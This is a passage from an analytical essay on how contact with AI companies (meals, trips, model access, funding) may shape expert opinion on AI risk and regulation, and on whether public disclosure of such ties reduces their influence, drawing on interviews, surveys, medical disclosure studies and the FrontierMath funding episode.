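Wei and colleagues held their 17 interviews in January and February 2024. They spoke to a congressional staffer, academics, grantmakers and people at think tanks and advocacy groups. None of the interviewees worked for a company developing general-purpose AI at the time. The interviewer showed them a table of ways an industry can influence policy and asked which currently mattered most in AI.

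In 15 interviews, experts named agenda-setting, which means steering policymakers towards some problems and solutions and away from others. In 13, they named advocacy, including private meetings and salon dinners. Academic capture, in which company money and computing power influence what universities study, came up in 10 interviews, and cultural capture through status came up in 7.

These counts reflect suspicions, and showing people a list makes them more likely to mention what is on it. The sample was small, and the researchers found some of the interviewees through people they knew. They asked about the policy process, so the interviewees did not have to say whether a company had changed their own minds.

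The interviews are better evidence of what companies do, since some interviewees had seen it firsthand. One had attended dinners that stretched the limits on gifts "to their broadest definition". Another pointed out that a speaking invitation can be a kind of gift that ethics rules miss. A former congressional staffer said companies can back people who already sincerely hold convenient views, without paying anyone to adopt new ones. Such selection could tilt the debate without influencing any expert's views.

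Most interviewees did not think that industry had captured US AI policy. None suggested that regulators had come to identify with the AI industry in the way Kwak thought bank regulators identified with bankers.

In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of influence in news coverage. They listed 27 known patterns of corporate capture and searched for them in 100 articles published around four events between 2023 and 2025: the final negotiations over the European Union's AI Act and the international AI summits in the UK, South Korea and France. They found 249 cases. The most common patterns were "narrative capture", such as the claim that regulation stifles innovation, and "elusion of law", which covers breaking or stretching laws on competition, privacy, copyright and labour.

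The count shows that these patterns are easy to find when companies have most reason to lobby, but not how common they are at other times. Several articles may also have described the same episode. Some cases, such as copyright infringement, have little to do with changing anyone's opinion. The framework covers only corporate influence, so it can't show whether companies made their case more often or more effectively than their opponents. In the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight*, the researchers acknowledge that they cannot draw a causal link between attempts at capture and the disenfranchisement of citizens.

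The news study is weaker evidence about expert opinion than the interviews. It documents what companies said and did in public, but an expert who heard all of it may have remained unconvinced.

### Comparing experts by employer

If contact with AI companies improves people's opinion of them, the people with the most contact should have the highest opinion. Several surveys offer a rough check by comparing experts who work for companies with experts at universities.

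*How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, a Pew Research Center survey of 1,013 American experts from August to October 2024, shows the clearest gap between experts at universities and those at private companies. Among university experts, 60% had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those at private companies. The two groups had similar confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI.

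Employment may not explain all of the 21-point gap. In the survey, 63% of men expected AI to have a positive effect on the country, compared with 36% of women. If the company experts included more men, gender could account for some of the gap. Pew also did not weight the answers, because nobody knows what a representative sample of AI experts would look like.

A British survey found a smaller difference on a question where companies had money at stake. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analysed answers from 4,260 researchers who had recently published on AI. According to Tech Brew (2025), 25% of those in industry thought companies should be free to train their models on any publicly available data, compared with 20% of the British public. Academics were closer to the public and more likely to want companies to get the creator's explicit permission.

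The differences are harder to see on AI risk itself. The table shows how much the people in Field's survey agreed with five statements, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). AGI (artificial general intelligence) here means AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
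| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

People in industry were slightly more inclined than academics to call the risks overstated, but less inclined to say that AGI was too distant to worry about or that safety work was a waste of time. The survey had at most about 18 industry respondents, so each gap has a standard error of at least 0.3 points, and none is clearly different from zero.

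The safety researchers stand out much more. Most came from one fellowship programme in Cambridge, which also funded the survey. People presumably apply to it because they already worry about AI, so their answers show how strongly selection can affect a group's average.

Two larger projects found little difference between groups in what they expect AI to do. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) compared employees of AI companies with economists, policy researchers, forecasters with excellent track records and the general public. The median person in every group expected the US economy to grow by 2.5% a year, and people disagreed much more within groups than between them. *Introducing LEAP* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025), which reports the first results from a panel of experts regularly surveyed about AI, also found no systematic differences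 between computer scientists, economists, industry professionals and policy professionals.

Together, the surveys suggest that people in industry differ from other experts more in their trust in companies than in their forecasts. Either influence or selection could explain this, since people who distrust AI companies may avoid working for them. Selection can also make industry staff more concerned about risk, since some people join company safety teams because they think AI is dangerous.

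Employment is also a poor stand-in for attending a dinner or a tour, because an employee has a salary and often shares in the company, which are much stronger ties than a guest has. Many academics have had ties to industry too. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) cites research finding that a large majority of the computer science faculty examined had at some point worked for, or received funding or awards from, large technology companies. Comparing company staff with academics therefore means comparing people with a current tie to people who often had an earlier one, which could understate any effect such ties have on opinion.

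How researchers recruit experts can matter more than where the experts work. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk. For 18 of them, the experts on average saw at least a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years if companies and governments carried on as usual. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. Yet when O’Donovan and colleagues asked researchers for their biggest worry about AI, only 3% named existential risk.

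These results are compatible, because someone can think a catastrophe fairly likely and still worry more about fraud. The two surveys also reached different people. Saeri and colleagues sought specialists in AI risk, and some of their experts had volunteered. They warn that volunteers may be more concerned than other experts. If a study of company contact recruited guests through one channel and its comparison group through another, researchers could easily mistake this kind of difference for an effect of the contact.

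### What people close to the companies describe

Surveys that group experts by employer also miss friendships, shared offices and hopes of a future job. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* describes such ties throughout the field and reports that it would be hard to find an AI safety researcher in the San Francisco Bay Area without close friends, colleagues or partners in the same office or at a leading AI company. Transformer's own main funder also pays for much of the research it describes.

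One former OpenAI employee, who asked for anonymity for fear of professional retaliation, described an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who checked papers and blog posts before publication. He said most comments from outside the research team were about how the work would look, and that researchers avoided projects they didn't expect to get cleared. A former OpenAI researcher said claims about how good AI would be were held to a much lower standard than claims about its downsides.

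If these accounts are accurate, a company can affect outside opinion without meeting anyone, because experts who read only the published research would see too little of the bad news. The accounts are weaker evidence about whether the researchers themselves had changed their minds, since someone who drops a project to avoid a fight over publication may still believe it was important.

Jacob Hilton, who worked at OpenAI from 2018 to 2023, gives a different account. He felt relatively well insulated from commercial pressure and says there was still room for research with no commercial use, though he thinks staying insulated would probably be harder now. Both accounts could be true if they describe different teams or years. Both also come from former employees, and current employees who are happy with their judgment have less reason to discuss it with a journalist.

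Another complaint is that AI companies influence what researchers choose to study. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety called the surge of interest in mechanistic interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, "misguided". He attributed the field's popularity to the views of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. If he is right, they have had a substantial influence on expert opinion, but the field might also have grown because its results were interesting. Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, and her co-author Sarah Wiegreffe give more mundane reasons for academics' interest, including that students need advisers and funders need people to fund.

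Defenders of close ties say these ties help researchers understand the technology. The most advanced models are inside companies, and friends can share information much faster than journals can publish it. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluator Apollo Research, said that three months at the frontier of AI is like three years elsewhere. David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, said many researchers feel they have to work in industry to study the best models. But some company employees told Transformer that they had little more access than academics did. Transformer's sources thought that people generally handled the tension between friendship and scrutiny in good faith.

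Close ties to an AI company could both improve an expert's knowledge and distort her judgment. If she has seen confidential results, she may be right to trust them over a critic's guess. But she may also get used to discounting anyone who hasn't seen them, which would make it harder for critics to correct her mistakes. Critics have friends, funders and reputations too, and the people around them may reward alarm the way a company rewards reassurance. First-hand accounts can't settle which group judges the risk more accurately, because each can attribute the other's views to its surroundings.

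### Would contact make experts more worried or less?

Contact with AI companies might make experts more worried about risk, if they believe what the companies' leaders say. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Drug sales representatives, by contrast, meet doctors to promote their company's drug, so people might expect contact with that industry to make doctors less worried about its products.

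Contact with an AI company could affect at least three separate opinions: how dangerous an expert thinks AI is, how much she trusts the company, and whether she wants binding rules. Suppose a policy analyst thinks there is a 5% chance of an AI catastrophe. She spends a day at a company whose researchers describe the dangers frankly, and raises her estimate to 15%. She also decides that these researchers are the most careful people in the industry. She might now want strict laws because she thinks the danger is greater, or oppose them because she fears they would slow the company down and let a careless rival get ahead.

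Transformer accuses AI companies of encouraging this combination of fear and trust. It argues that their leaders warn powerful AI could be catastrophic, then say they must build it quickly before someone worse does. Transformer calls this "safety-washing", which implies that the warnings are partly a sales technique. Outsiders can't easily tell whether that is true, but a guest could react the same way to a sincere warning.

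Some of the experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed worried that when companies announce voluntary safety policies, they help set the agenda for regulation and give policymakers the impression that the industry is being thoughtful. Most interviewees feared that industry influence would lead to weak rules or none.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey from May and June 2026, hints at how differently people can interpret the same company's behaviour. It asked when the US, UK or EU would first restrict the release of an AI model on safety grounds. Some forecasters who expected this soon cited Anthropic's voluntary decision to hold back its Mythos model as evidence that dangerous capabilities had arrived. Others expected restrictions later because they thought voluntary restraint by companies would replace government action. These forecasters were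 predicting what governments would do, not saying what they wanted, and they were reacting to public news. Still, a company that shows restraint could plausibly increase concern about AI while making regulation seem less urgent.

Guests might also become more concerned because of the people they meet around a company. Some researchers study "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues its own aims. According to a paper quoted in Transformer, these researchers are a tight-knit group, already worried about advanced AI, who may read too much into ambiguous behaviour. An outsider who joins their social circle could become more worried for reasons that have little to do with the evidence.

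### A lecture that changed some minds

The closest thing to a test of a hosted event's effect on opinion is a public lecture of about an hour at Harvard in March 2026, though no AI company hosted it. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that sufficiently advanced AI could wipe out humanity. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then presented counterarguments, and the audience asked questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the results of an anonymous survey that 89 of the roughly 180 attendees completed both before and after the event.

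Survey respondents estimated how likely AI was to cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, if companies kept developing it largely unimpeded. The average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The table excludes one person who had never heard the arguments before.

| How much they had heard before | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
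|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The newcomers' answers changed the most. If company events affect people the same way, a tour may change a congressional aide's views more than those of a researcher who has followed the subject for years. But the expert row contains only ten people, two of whom changed their answer.

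The study has no comparison group, and no later survey checked whether the change lasted. Some people may have raised their estimates because they had just spent an hour with a speaker who hoped they would. That speaker, Soares, was also one of the study's two authors. The event probably still had some immediate effect, because it is hard to see what else would have moved so many people in the same direction within an hour.

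A survey taken only after Soares's talk would have been misleading. Before he spoke, the median audience member already put the risk at 40–60%, compared with a median of 5% in a 2023 survey of AI researchers that used similar wording. The two surveys differ in several ways, but much of that gap probably reflects who wanted to attend a talk based on a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Comparing the audience after the talk with the researchers would have suggested that the talk changed opinions by more than 50 points, when the average change was about six.

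Written arguments had less effect in Field's survey. Each participant read one of four randomly assigned texts, three of which warned about advanced technology, including one by the prominent AI researcher Stuart Russell. Concern rose slightly after the reading, but the changes were too small to distinguish from chance. Only 87 people got past this stage, or about 22 per text, so the experiment could have missed a small or moderate effect. It also tested only a few minutes of reading, without the conversation or hospitality of a company event.

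### Inviting guests by lottery

If more people want to attend a company's event than it has room for, the company could choose guests by lottery and compare their later opinions with those of the people not chosen. Henry Manne's courses for judges came close to such a lottery by accident, because judges who applied too late had to wait.

An independent research team would ask everyone who wanted to attend about AI risk, their trust in the host and their support for binding rules. A lottery would then decide who got a place. The team would survey winners and losers straight after the event and again six months later, and would not share individual answers with the company. The second survey would help show whether any effect lasted, since the effect of drug companies' meals on doctors' prescribing faded within about a year. The team could offer losers a place at another event after the study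 to give them a reason to keep answering.

The researchers should compare everyone who won a place, including those who didn't attend, with everyone who didn't win one. Excluding the winners who stayed away would reintroduce selection bias, because the people who lose interest in visiting a company may be the ones who like it least.

The number of people needed depends on how large a change the researchers want to detect and how much experts disagree to begin with. The usual formula is

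*people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation ÷ change)²*

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the study an 80% chance of detecting a real change of the chosen size. Suppose experts' estimates of the risk have a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, and the researchers want to detect an average change of five points. The last term is then (25/5)², or 25, so the study needs 2 × 7.84 × 25 = 392 people per group, or 784 altogether.

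The number changes a good deal under different assumptions. Each row in the table makes one change to this calculation.

| Change to the calculation | People per group |
|---|---|
| None | 392 |
| The analysis adjusts for answers before the event, which have a correlation of 0.7 with later answers | 200 |
| Only 80% of the winners attend | 613 |
| The researchers test all three opinions, with a stricter standard to avoid false alarms | 524 |

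The first survey nearly halves the number of people needed because it accounts for much of the disagreement that existed before anyone attended.

Researchers would also have to decide in advance how to measure a change. A five-point rise doubles a risk estimate of 5% but increases an estimate of 50% by only a tenth. Guests may also give polite answers about a company that recently hosted them. To get a better idea of whether the event had changed participants' professional judgment, researchers could ask them to write advice on a draft law and have people who don't know who attended assess it.

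A lottery with these two groups would measure the effect of the whole event. The team could separate the effect of the information from that of the host by having a third group hear the same material at a university, with no company staff present. That would require roughly another 392 people.

### What smaller studies could show

Few company events are close to this size. Ten congressional aides went on the trip to Austin, and about 15 Christian leaders attended Anthropic's summit. A study comparing 20 guests with 20 people who lost the lottery could reliably detect only a change of at least about 22 points, or about 16 if it adjusted for earlier answers. It could therefore miss a ten-point change in opinion.

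Several companies could solve this by using the same survey and pooling the results. Ten events with 20 guests and 20 lottery losers each would be enough to detect a five-point change after adjusting for earlier answers. The sample would need to be somewhat larger if guests at the same event influenced one another, because their answers would no longer be independent. The average could also mislead if one company made its guests more worried and another made them less worried, so the researchers would also have to report results for different kinds of host.

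Companies may not want to take part, because a finding of no effect would make their events look like a poor use of money, and critics could quote a finding of a large effect. A university or foundation that runs its own AI courses could hold a lottery more easily, but this would not show what happens when the host has a product to defend.

Researchers could also study this question without a lottery. The Forecasting Research Institute already surveys the same experts repeatedly. If it also asked them each time about meals, trips, funding and access from AI companies, researchers could compare each expert's views before and after the first contact, as Carey, Lieber and Miller did with doctors' prescriptions. This method couldn't rule out every coincidence, but it would track experts through actual contact with companies.

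Some of the panel's questions, such as how much money cybercriminals steal, will also have answers within a year or two. If experts forecast these better after visiting a company, they probably learned something there. If they came to trust the company more but forecast no better, it would be harder to argue that the visit had simply informed them.

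## Does disclosing the contact reduce its influence?

Disclosing a company-hosted dinner doesn't undo it, so disclosure can reduce influence only by changing how somebody behaves. It might deter the company from offering the dinner or the expert from accepting. It might also make an expert who accepted more careful about her advice, or help her audience discount that advice. Most of the evidence on deterrence comes from medicine. The evidence on the other two effects comes mainly from experiments and is much less encouraging.

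### Payments to doctors after the Sunshine Act

Under the Physician Payments Sunshine Act of 2010, companies have had to record payments to doctors since August 2013, and anyone has been able to look them up in the Open Payments database since September 2014. Contact didn't stop. In 2014, 624,730 doctors received payments, and 94% of them got meals. It is harder to tell how many doctors would have received payments without the law.

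Cheng, Duan and Zhou (2024), in *Assessing the impact of the Physician Payments Sunshine Act*, took advantage of the fact that a few states already had disclosure laws. If national reporting deters payments, they should fall most where reporting is new. The researchers therefore compared Massachusetts and Minnesota, which had earlier laws, with four neighbouring states each. They estimated

*effect = change where reporting was new − change where it already existed*

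The data covered meals and travel from four large drug companies between 2012 and 2019. After the national law took effect, the number of doctors receiving meals fell by about 890 a year more in the average state neighbouring Massachusetts than in Massachusetts itself. The difference between Minnesota and its neighbours was about the same. Spending on meals also fell more in the neighbouring states, though the difference was not statistically significant for Massachusetts. Travel payments showed no clear change.

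These estimates are less reliable than they look. Each comparison has only 16 data points, and Massachusetts eased its restrictions on company meals in 2012. If companies then fed more doctors there, neighbouring states would appear to decline by comparison even if the national law had no effect. The study might also understate the effect, because its figures for 2012 and 2013 come from reports that legal settlements had forced companies to publish, so payments in the "before" years were already public.

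The same researchers reached a different result in a second study, *From symbolism to substance* (Cheng, Duan and Zhou, 2025). Using data from 2012 to 2015, they matched four states that had passed early laws with similar states that hadn't. After national reporting began, travel spending fell 44% more in Maryland than in Massachusetts. The researchers infer that Massachusetts's own law had already cut travel spending by that much. They found no such gap for meals, whereas their first study found that the Massachusetts law affected meals but had no clear effect on travel.

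Cheng and colleagues conclude that disclosure laws work only when they are comprehensive, public and enforced. The laws did differ a great deal.

| Law | In force | Smallest payment reported | What the public could see | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Massachusetts | From 2009 | $50 | Individual payments, online | $5,000 per violation |
| Minnesota | 1994–2013 | $100 | Records on request by email | $10,000 per violation |
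| Maine | 2003–2011 | $25 | Totals only | $1,000 plus legal fees |
| West Virginia | 2004–2011 | $100 | Totals only | None defined |
| National | From 2013 | $10 | Individual payments, searchable and downloadable | $1.15 million in total |

Their conclusion is plausible, but the payment data barely test it. Maine and West Virginia repealed their laws in 2011, before the data begin, so the study couldn't have detected what those laws did while they were in force. Travel spending fell about 51% more in Idaho, the match for Minnesota, than in Minnesota itself. That gap is larger than the one in Maryland, but the estimate was too imprecise to be statistically significant (p = 0.06). Cheng and colleagues describe Minnesota's law as having a negligible impact, which is a stronger claim than this estimate can support.

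Publishing the records may have little further effect once everyone knows that companies are collecting them. Guo, Sriram and Manchanda (2021), in *The Effect of Information Disclosure on Industry Payments to Physicians*, followed payments for 16 diabetes drugs to 50,000 doctors over 29 months. On average, monthly payments did not change significantly when the data went online. They may even have risen for expensive drugs and for doctors who prescribed heavily. This may be consistent with a fall in meals from 2013, because doctors who didn't want to appear in the database had reason to refuse lunches as soon as companies began recording them.

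### Prescribing after the Massachusetts law

Fewer lunches matter only if they change doctors' decisions. *Regulating Conflicts of Interest in Medicine Through Public Disclosure* (Chao and Larkin, 2022) compared prescriptions for 262 drugs by 5,730 doctors in Massachusetts and other states before and after the 2009 law. Massachusetts doctors prescribed fewer brand-name drugs after the law, mainly because those who had prescribed a lot of them cut back. UCLA Anderson Review's *Public Disclosure of Drug Company Gifts*, which describes a slightly different sample, puts the fall in prescriptions for marketed drugs at about 4%.

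Some of this change came before the state had released any data, so patients looking up their doctors can't have caused it. Chao and Larkin suggest that some doctors changed what they accepted and prescribed to avoid appearing biased. Doctors who accepted the most from companies showed no significant change, according to UCLA Anderson Review. This is partly to be expected, because doctors who still took large payments after the law were the ones it had failed to deter.

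*Let the Sunshine In* (Guo, Sriram and Manchanda, 2020) found a far larger effect from the same law. It used insurance claims to compare doctors in counties on either side of the Massachusetts border. Prescriptions fell by 46–54% for branded statins, 50–56% for branded antidepressants and 31–32% for branded antipsychotics, according to Medical Xpress' *The impact of disclosure laws on prescription patterns* (2020).

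It is hard to believe that fewer meals caused falls this large. Carey, Lieber and Miller found that a first payment raised the number of patients on a drug by only about 2%, so ending every lunch in the state shouldn't have halved prescribing. A fall of around 4% seems much more credible. Prescriptions for generic drugs fell too, although their makers rarely pay doctors. Guo and colleagues suspect that doctors began to watch themselves for overdiagnosis. Something else may also have changed in Massachusetts, or among patients whose insurer supplied the claims.

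Even that may not be due to disclosure alone. The Massachusetts law also banned gifts, restricted meals and required companies to train their staff and audit their own compliance. Maine and West Virginia published only statewide totals, and Cheng and colleagues cite a study by Pham-Kanter, Alexander and Nair that found negligible effects on brand-name prescribing there. One likely reason for the difference is that no particular doctor can be embarrassed by statewide totals. But the Massachusetts gift ban could explain it just as well, and these studies can't separate the two.

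### Advice about jars of coins

An experiment in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) suggests that when an expert accepts an industry dinner, disclosing it could make her advice worse. Cain's dissertation of the same name describes the experiment in detail.

The researchers recruited 147 students and made each one an adviser or an estimator. Estimators guessed the value of the coins in six jars, but saw each jar for only about ten seconds, from about three feet away. Advisers could examine the jars closely and knew that each held between $10 and $30. For each jar, every adviser wrote down a suggested value, which went to a randomly chosen estimator.

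An estimator could earn $5 for a guess within 50 cents of the true value, less for a bigger error, and nothing for one over $5. Some advisers also earned more when their estimator was accurate. The others had a conflict of interest, because they earned more the further the estimate was above the true value, up to $5.50. In half of the groups with a conflict, the estimator saw a line in large bold type under the suggestion explaining how the adviser earned money.

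The jars held $18.16 on average.

| Average per jar | Adviser gains from accuracy | Undisclosed conflict | Disclosed conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |
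| Adviser's earnings | $1.69 | $1.50 | $1.86 |

Advisers with a disclosed conflict exaggerated more than twice as much, relative to their own private estimates, as those with an undisclosed one. Estimators did discount the advice more after the warning, but not by enough:

*rise in guess = rise in suggestion − rise in discount = $4.00 − $2.67 = $1.33*

With disclosure, overestimates and underestimates cancelled out, so the average guess was almost exactly right. But the guess for a typical jar was further from the truth than without disclosure. The increases in exaggeration and error were statistically significant, while the changes in earnings were not quite significant.

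The researchers offer two explanations for the worse advice. An adviser who expects the estimator to discount her suggestion may inflate it to compensate, which they call *strategic exaggeration*. She may also feel that misleading someone is fair once they have been warned, which they call *moral licensing*. *The Limits of Transparency* (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, 2011) describes follow-up studies that support both explanations, with stronger evidence for moral licensing. People judged biased advice less unethical if a disclosure came first. Among advisers whose advice changed with disclosure, many exaggerated more, but a smaller group toned down their advice for fear that estimators would dismiss it.

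The coin experiment was flawed because students tended to underestimate the value of the jars, so honest advice was too low and exaggeration sometimes brought it closer to the truth. A larger experiment, with 261 members of the Carnegie Mellon University community, used the sale prices of four houses in Pittsburgh, which participants could judge better. The prices averaged about $190,000. Advisers suggested $236,137 on average when their conflict was undisclosed and $255,394 when it was disclosed. Estimators again earned less with disclosure. A direct replication has since found the same effect on advisers, but the harm to estimators is less certain.

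These advisers gained directly whenever someone followed their bad advice. An expert who has attended a company dinner may gain nothing if a legislator agrees with her, so she has less reason to exaggerate. But she could still feel that disclosing the dinner had dealt with the problem.

### Distrusting the advice and following it anyway

Disclosure can also make advice more awkward to turn down. *The burden of disclosure* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, 2013) describes experiments in which people chose between two dice that offered different prizes. One die was worth more than twice as much as the other, but some advisers could win a prize only if the person they advised chose the worse one. Among people advised to choose the worse die, 52% did so when the adviser's interest was secret and 81% when the adviser disclosed it. People who were told of the interest reported trusting the advice less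 but feeling more pressure to help the adviser.

*Insinuation Anxiety* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, 2018) reports a similar result outside the laboratory. A man on a ferry offered passengers either $5 or a lottery ticket worth less on average for completing a survey. When he gave no advice, 8% took the ticket, and when he recommended it, 20% did. When he added that he would get a bonus if they took it, 42% did. Passengers didn't want to deprive him of the bonus or to imply that they thought he was biased.

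The pressure largely disappeared when a third party disclosed the conflict. In one version of the dice experiment, this reduced the share who followed the bad advice from 84% to 52%. People also resisted bad advice better when they could decide in private or had time to think. A congressional aide who learns from a public register that a company paid for an analyst's flight might therefore feel freer to discount her advice than one who hears it from her over coffee. The pressure over coffee would probably be weaker than on the ferry, because the analyst gets no bonus if the aide agrees, but the aide may still not want to appear to doubt her honesty.

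Even without this pressure, people often react little to a disclosure. In a trial at the Cleveland Clinic, Rose, Sah and colleagues sent randomly chosen patients letters about their doctors' financial ties to industry (*Patient responses to physician disclosures of industry conflicts of interest*). These patients knew more about the ties than patients who got no letter, but trusted their doctors just as much. Scientists don't seem to react much either. Maderer (2019) reports an experiment in which authors' declared conflicts made no difference to how journal reviewers rated their papers.

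The patients and reviewers may have looked at the evidence and decided that the conflicts didn't matter. But people also find it hard to ignore a number once they have seen it. Cain and Moore asked 112 students to estimate quantities such as the population of the United States, after showing them a figure that was 50% too high or too low. Some students read a warning that the figure came from someone trying to push their answer up or down. The warnings had no significant effect, and the students' answers still shifted towards the figures.

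Sah and Feiler (2020) point out that disclosure may also damage trust in an adviser who deserves it. Disclosures are particularly hard for readers of AI policy research to interpret. An estimator who learned how the adviser earned money knew that the advice was probably too high, but someone who learns that an analyst spent two days at Anthropic can't tell whether the visit made her too worried about AI, too trusting of the company, both, or simply better informed.

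Loewenstein and colleagues found that people gave less weight to conflicted advice when they could compare it with advice from someone without a conflict. They did so only when they saw both opinions at once, knew which adviser had the conflict, and could see that the conflicted advice was clearly biased. Cain and Banker (2020) similarly argue, in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, that experiments in which disclosure helps often make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose.

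### When experts can refuse

The advisers in the coin experiment couldn't avoid their conflict of interest, whereas an expert can usually turn down a dinner. In *Nothing to Declare*, Sah and Loewenstein (2014) tested whether being able to avoid the conflict makes a difference. Advisers saw a large grid of dots and knew how many were filled in. They then advised people who had seen only a small corner of the grid.

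When advisers had no choice about the conflict, disclosure again made their advice worse. On average it was too high by 92 dots with disclosure and by 29 without it. In the next experiment, advisers could choose to earn $5 if the other person's estimate was accurate, or $10 if it was at least 100 dots too high. Without disclosure, 63% chose the conflict, compared with 33% when they knew that the other person would find out about it. With disclosure, average advice was too high by 8 dots instead of 62, and the share of people who got the answer right rose from 14% to 35%.

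Refusing the conflict of interest cost advisers money on average, and most of those who refused gave ethical reasons. A third experiment, with university alumni, found that voluntary disclosure worked about as well as a requirement. With no disclosure, 39% accepted the conflict, compared with 23% when disclosure was voluntary and 16% when it was compulsory. But in the voluntary version, the other person learned if an adviser chose not to disclose. Voluntary disclosure would probably work less well if nobody noticed when it was missing.

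The effect of disclosure also depends on professional norms. *Conflict of interest disclosure as a reminder of professional norms* (Sah, 2019) found that disclosure usually made advice from real doctors and financial advisers less biased. Sah argues that it reminded them of their duty to put clients first. Research participants who played financial advisers tended to give more biased advice after disclosure, apparently because they expected people in that role to be self-interested. It isn't obvious which group AI policy experts resemble. An academic may feel a strong duty to the truth, but a policy analyst might answer to a funder, a think tank and the public at once.

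These results suggest that disclosure should reduce the influence of dinners and trips more than the influence of access. An academic who doesn't want to disclose a company dinner can decline the invitation without harming her research. An evaluator can't evaluate an unreleased model without access to it, so her conflict of interest is almost unavoidable. In the experiments, disclosure did harm when the conflict couldn't be avoided.

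### OpenAI and the FrontierMath benchmark

Disclosure's deterrent effect also depends on when people find out. FrontierMath is a set of very hard, unpublished mathematics problems for testing AI models. The research group Epoch AI released it in November 2024 but didn't name the benchmark's funder in its first paper about it. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had scored about 25%, compared with around 2% for earlier models.

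OpenAI paid for the FrontierMath benchmark. Fortune (2025) reports that Epoch AI's contract with OpenAI prevented it from disclosing this until the day o3 was announced. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* states that OpenAI commissioned 300 questions, owns them, and can see the questions and solutions for all but 50.

More than 60 mathematicians helped write the FrontierMath problems. According to The Decoder, they knew they had to keep their work confidential but did not know about OpenAI's role, even after the o3 announcement. One of Epoch's contractors made this public in *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The contractor wrote that most contributors thought only Epoch would use the problems, and believed that some of the benchmark paper's named authors hadn't known about the funding.

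Epoch's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, apologised in January 2025. By then it was too late for disclosure to deter any mathematician who would have refused to work on an OpenAI project, because the work was already done. It was also too late for people who had read about o3's score in December without knowing that OpenAI could see most of the questions.

None of this shows that OpenAI misused the problems. Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, believed that the company had reported its score accurately, but said that Epoch couldn't vouch for it until it had tested o3 on questions OpenAI hadn't seen. Such a test checks the result itself, which disclosure can't do. With 50 questions, a score of 25% would have a margin of error of about 12 percentage points either way, so the test could expose a badly inflated score but not a slightly inflated one.

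After the complaint, Epoch published the terms of OpenAI's ownership and access and worked on the set of withheld questions. It now also publishes a list of donations of $70,000 or more, with dates and, for some, a specific purpose. The largest recent one is $22.7 million from the grantmaker Coefficient Giving in October 2026. The list shows who pays for Epoch's work, but it isn't designed to cover what individual staff accept. The $1,774 trip to Austin would be far below its threshold.

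METR's disclosures cover access and social ties, and House aides' filings cover meals and travel. Academics usually don't have to report either kind of contact to a public office. A reader who wanted to know about one expert's meals, travel and access would have to look in several places, and for many experts would find nothing.

### What a useful entry would contain

A public register could still be worth having if it deterred only some contacts. It would also give researchers data. The best research on doctors' meals was possible only because Open Payments recorded them. Cheng and colleagues report that prosecutors have used the database in at least three significant cases, and cite an official estimate that complying with the law costs companies $180 million a year. A register for AI would cover far fewer people, though an access agreement would take longer to describe than a meal.

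The entry below is invented. It describes a visit by an outside evaluator.

| What to record | Example |
|---|---|
| Host, and who paid | Northlake AI hosted the visit; a nonprofit that it funds paid for travel |
| Value | Travel $1,650; meals $240; free model use worth about $40,000 |
| Dates | Accepted 3 March; visited 9–11 April; access to the model until 30 September |
| Access terms | An unreleased model and interviews with staff; the company can end access at a week's notice |
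| Right to review or delay publication | The company can remove trade secrets and delay the report by 30 days; it removed two passages and did not ask for a delay |

The money is the easiest part to record but may be the least informative. Readers of the evaluator's report would probably learn more from the last two rows, which show what the company could take away and what it could stop her from publishing. Those rows should also cover any agreement to keep the relationship secret, since such a clause caused most of the trouble over FrontierMath.

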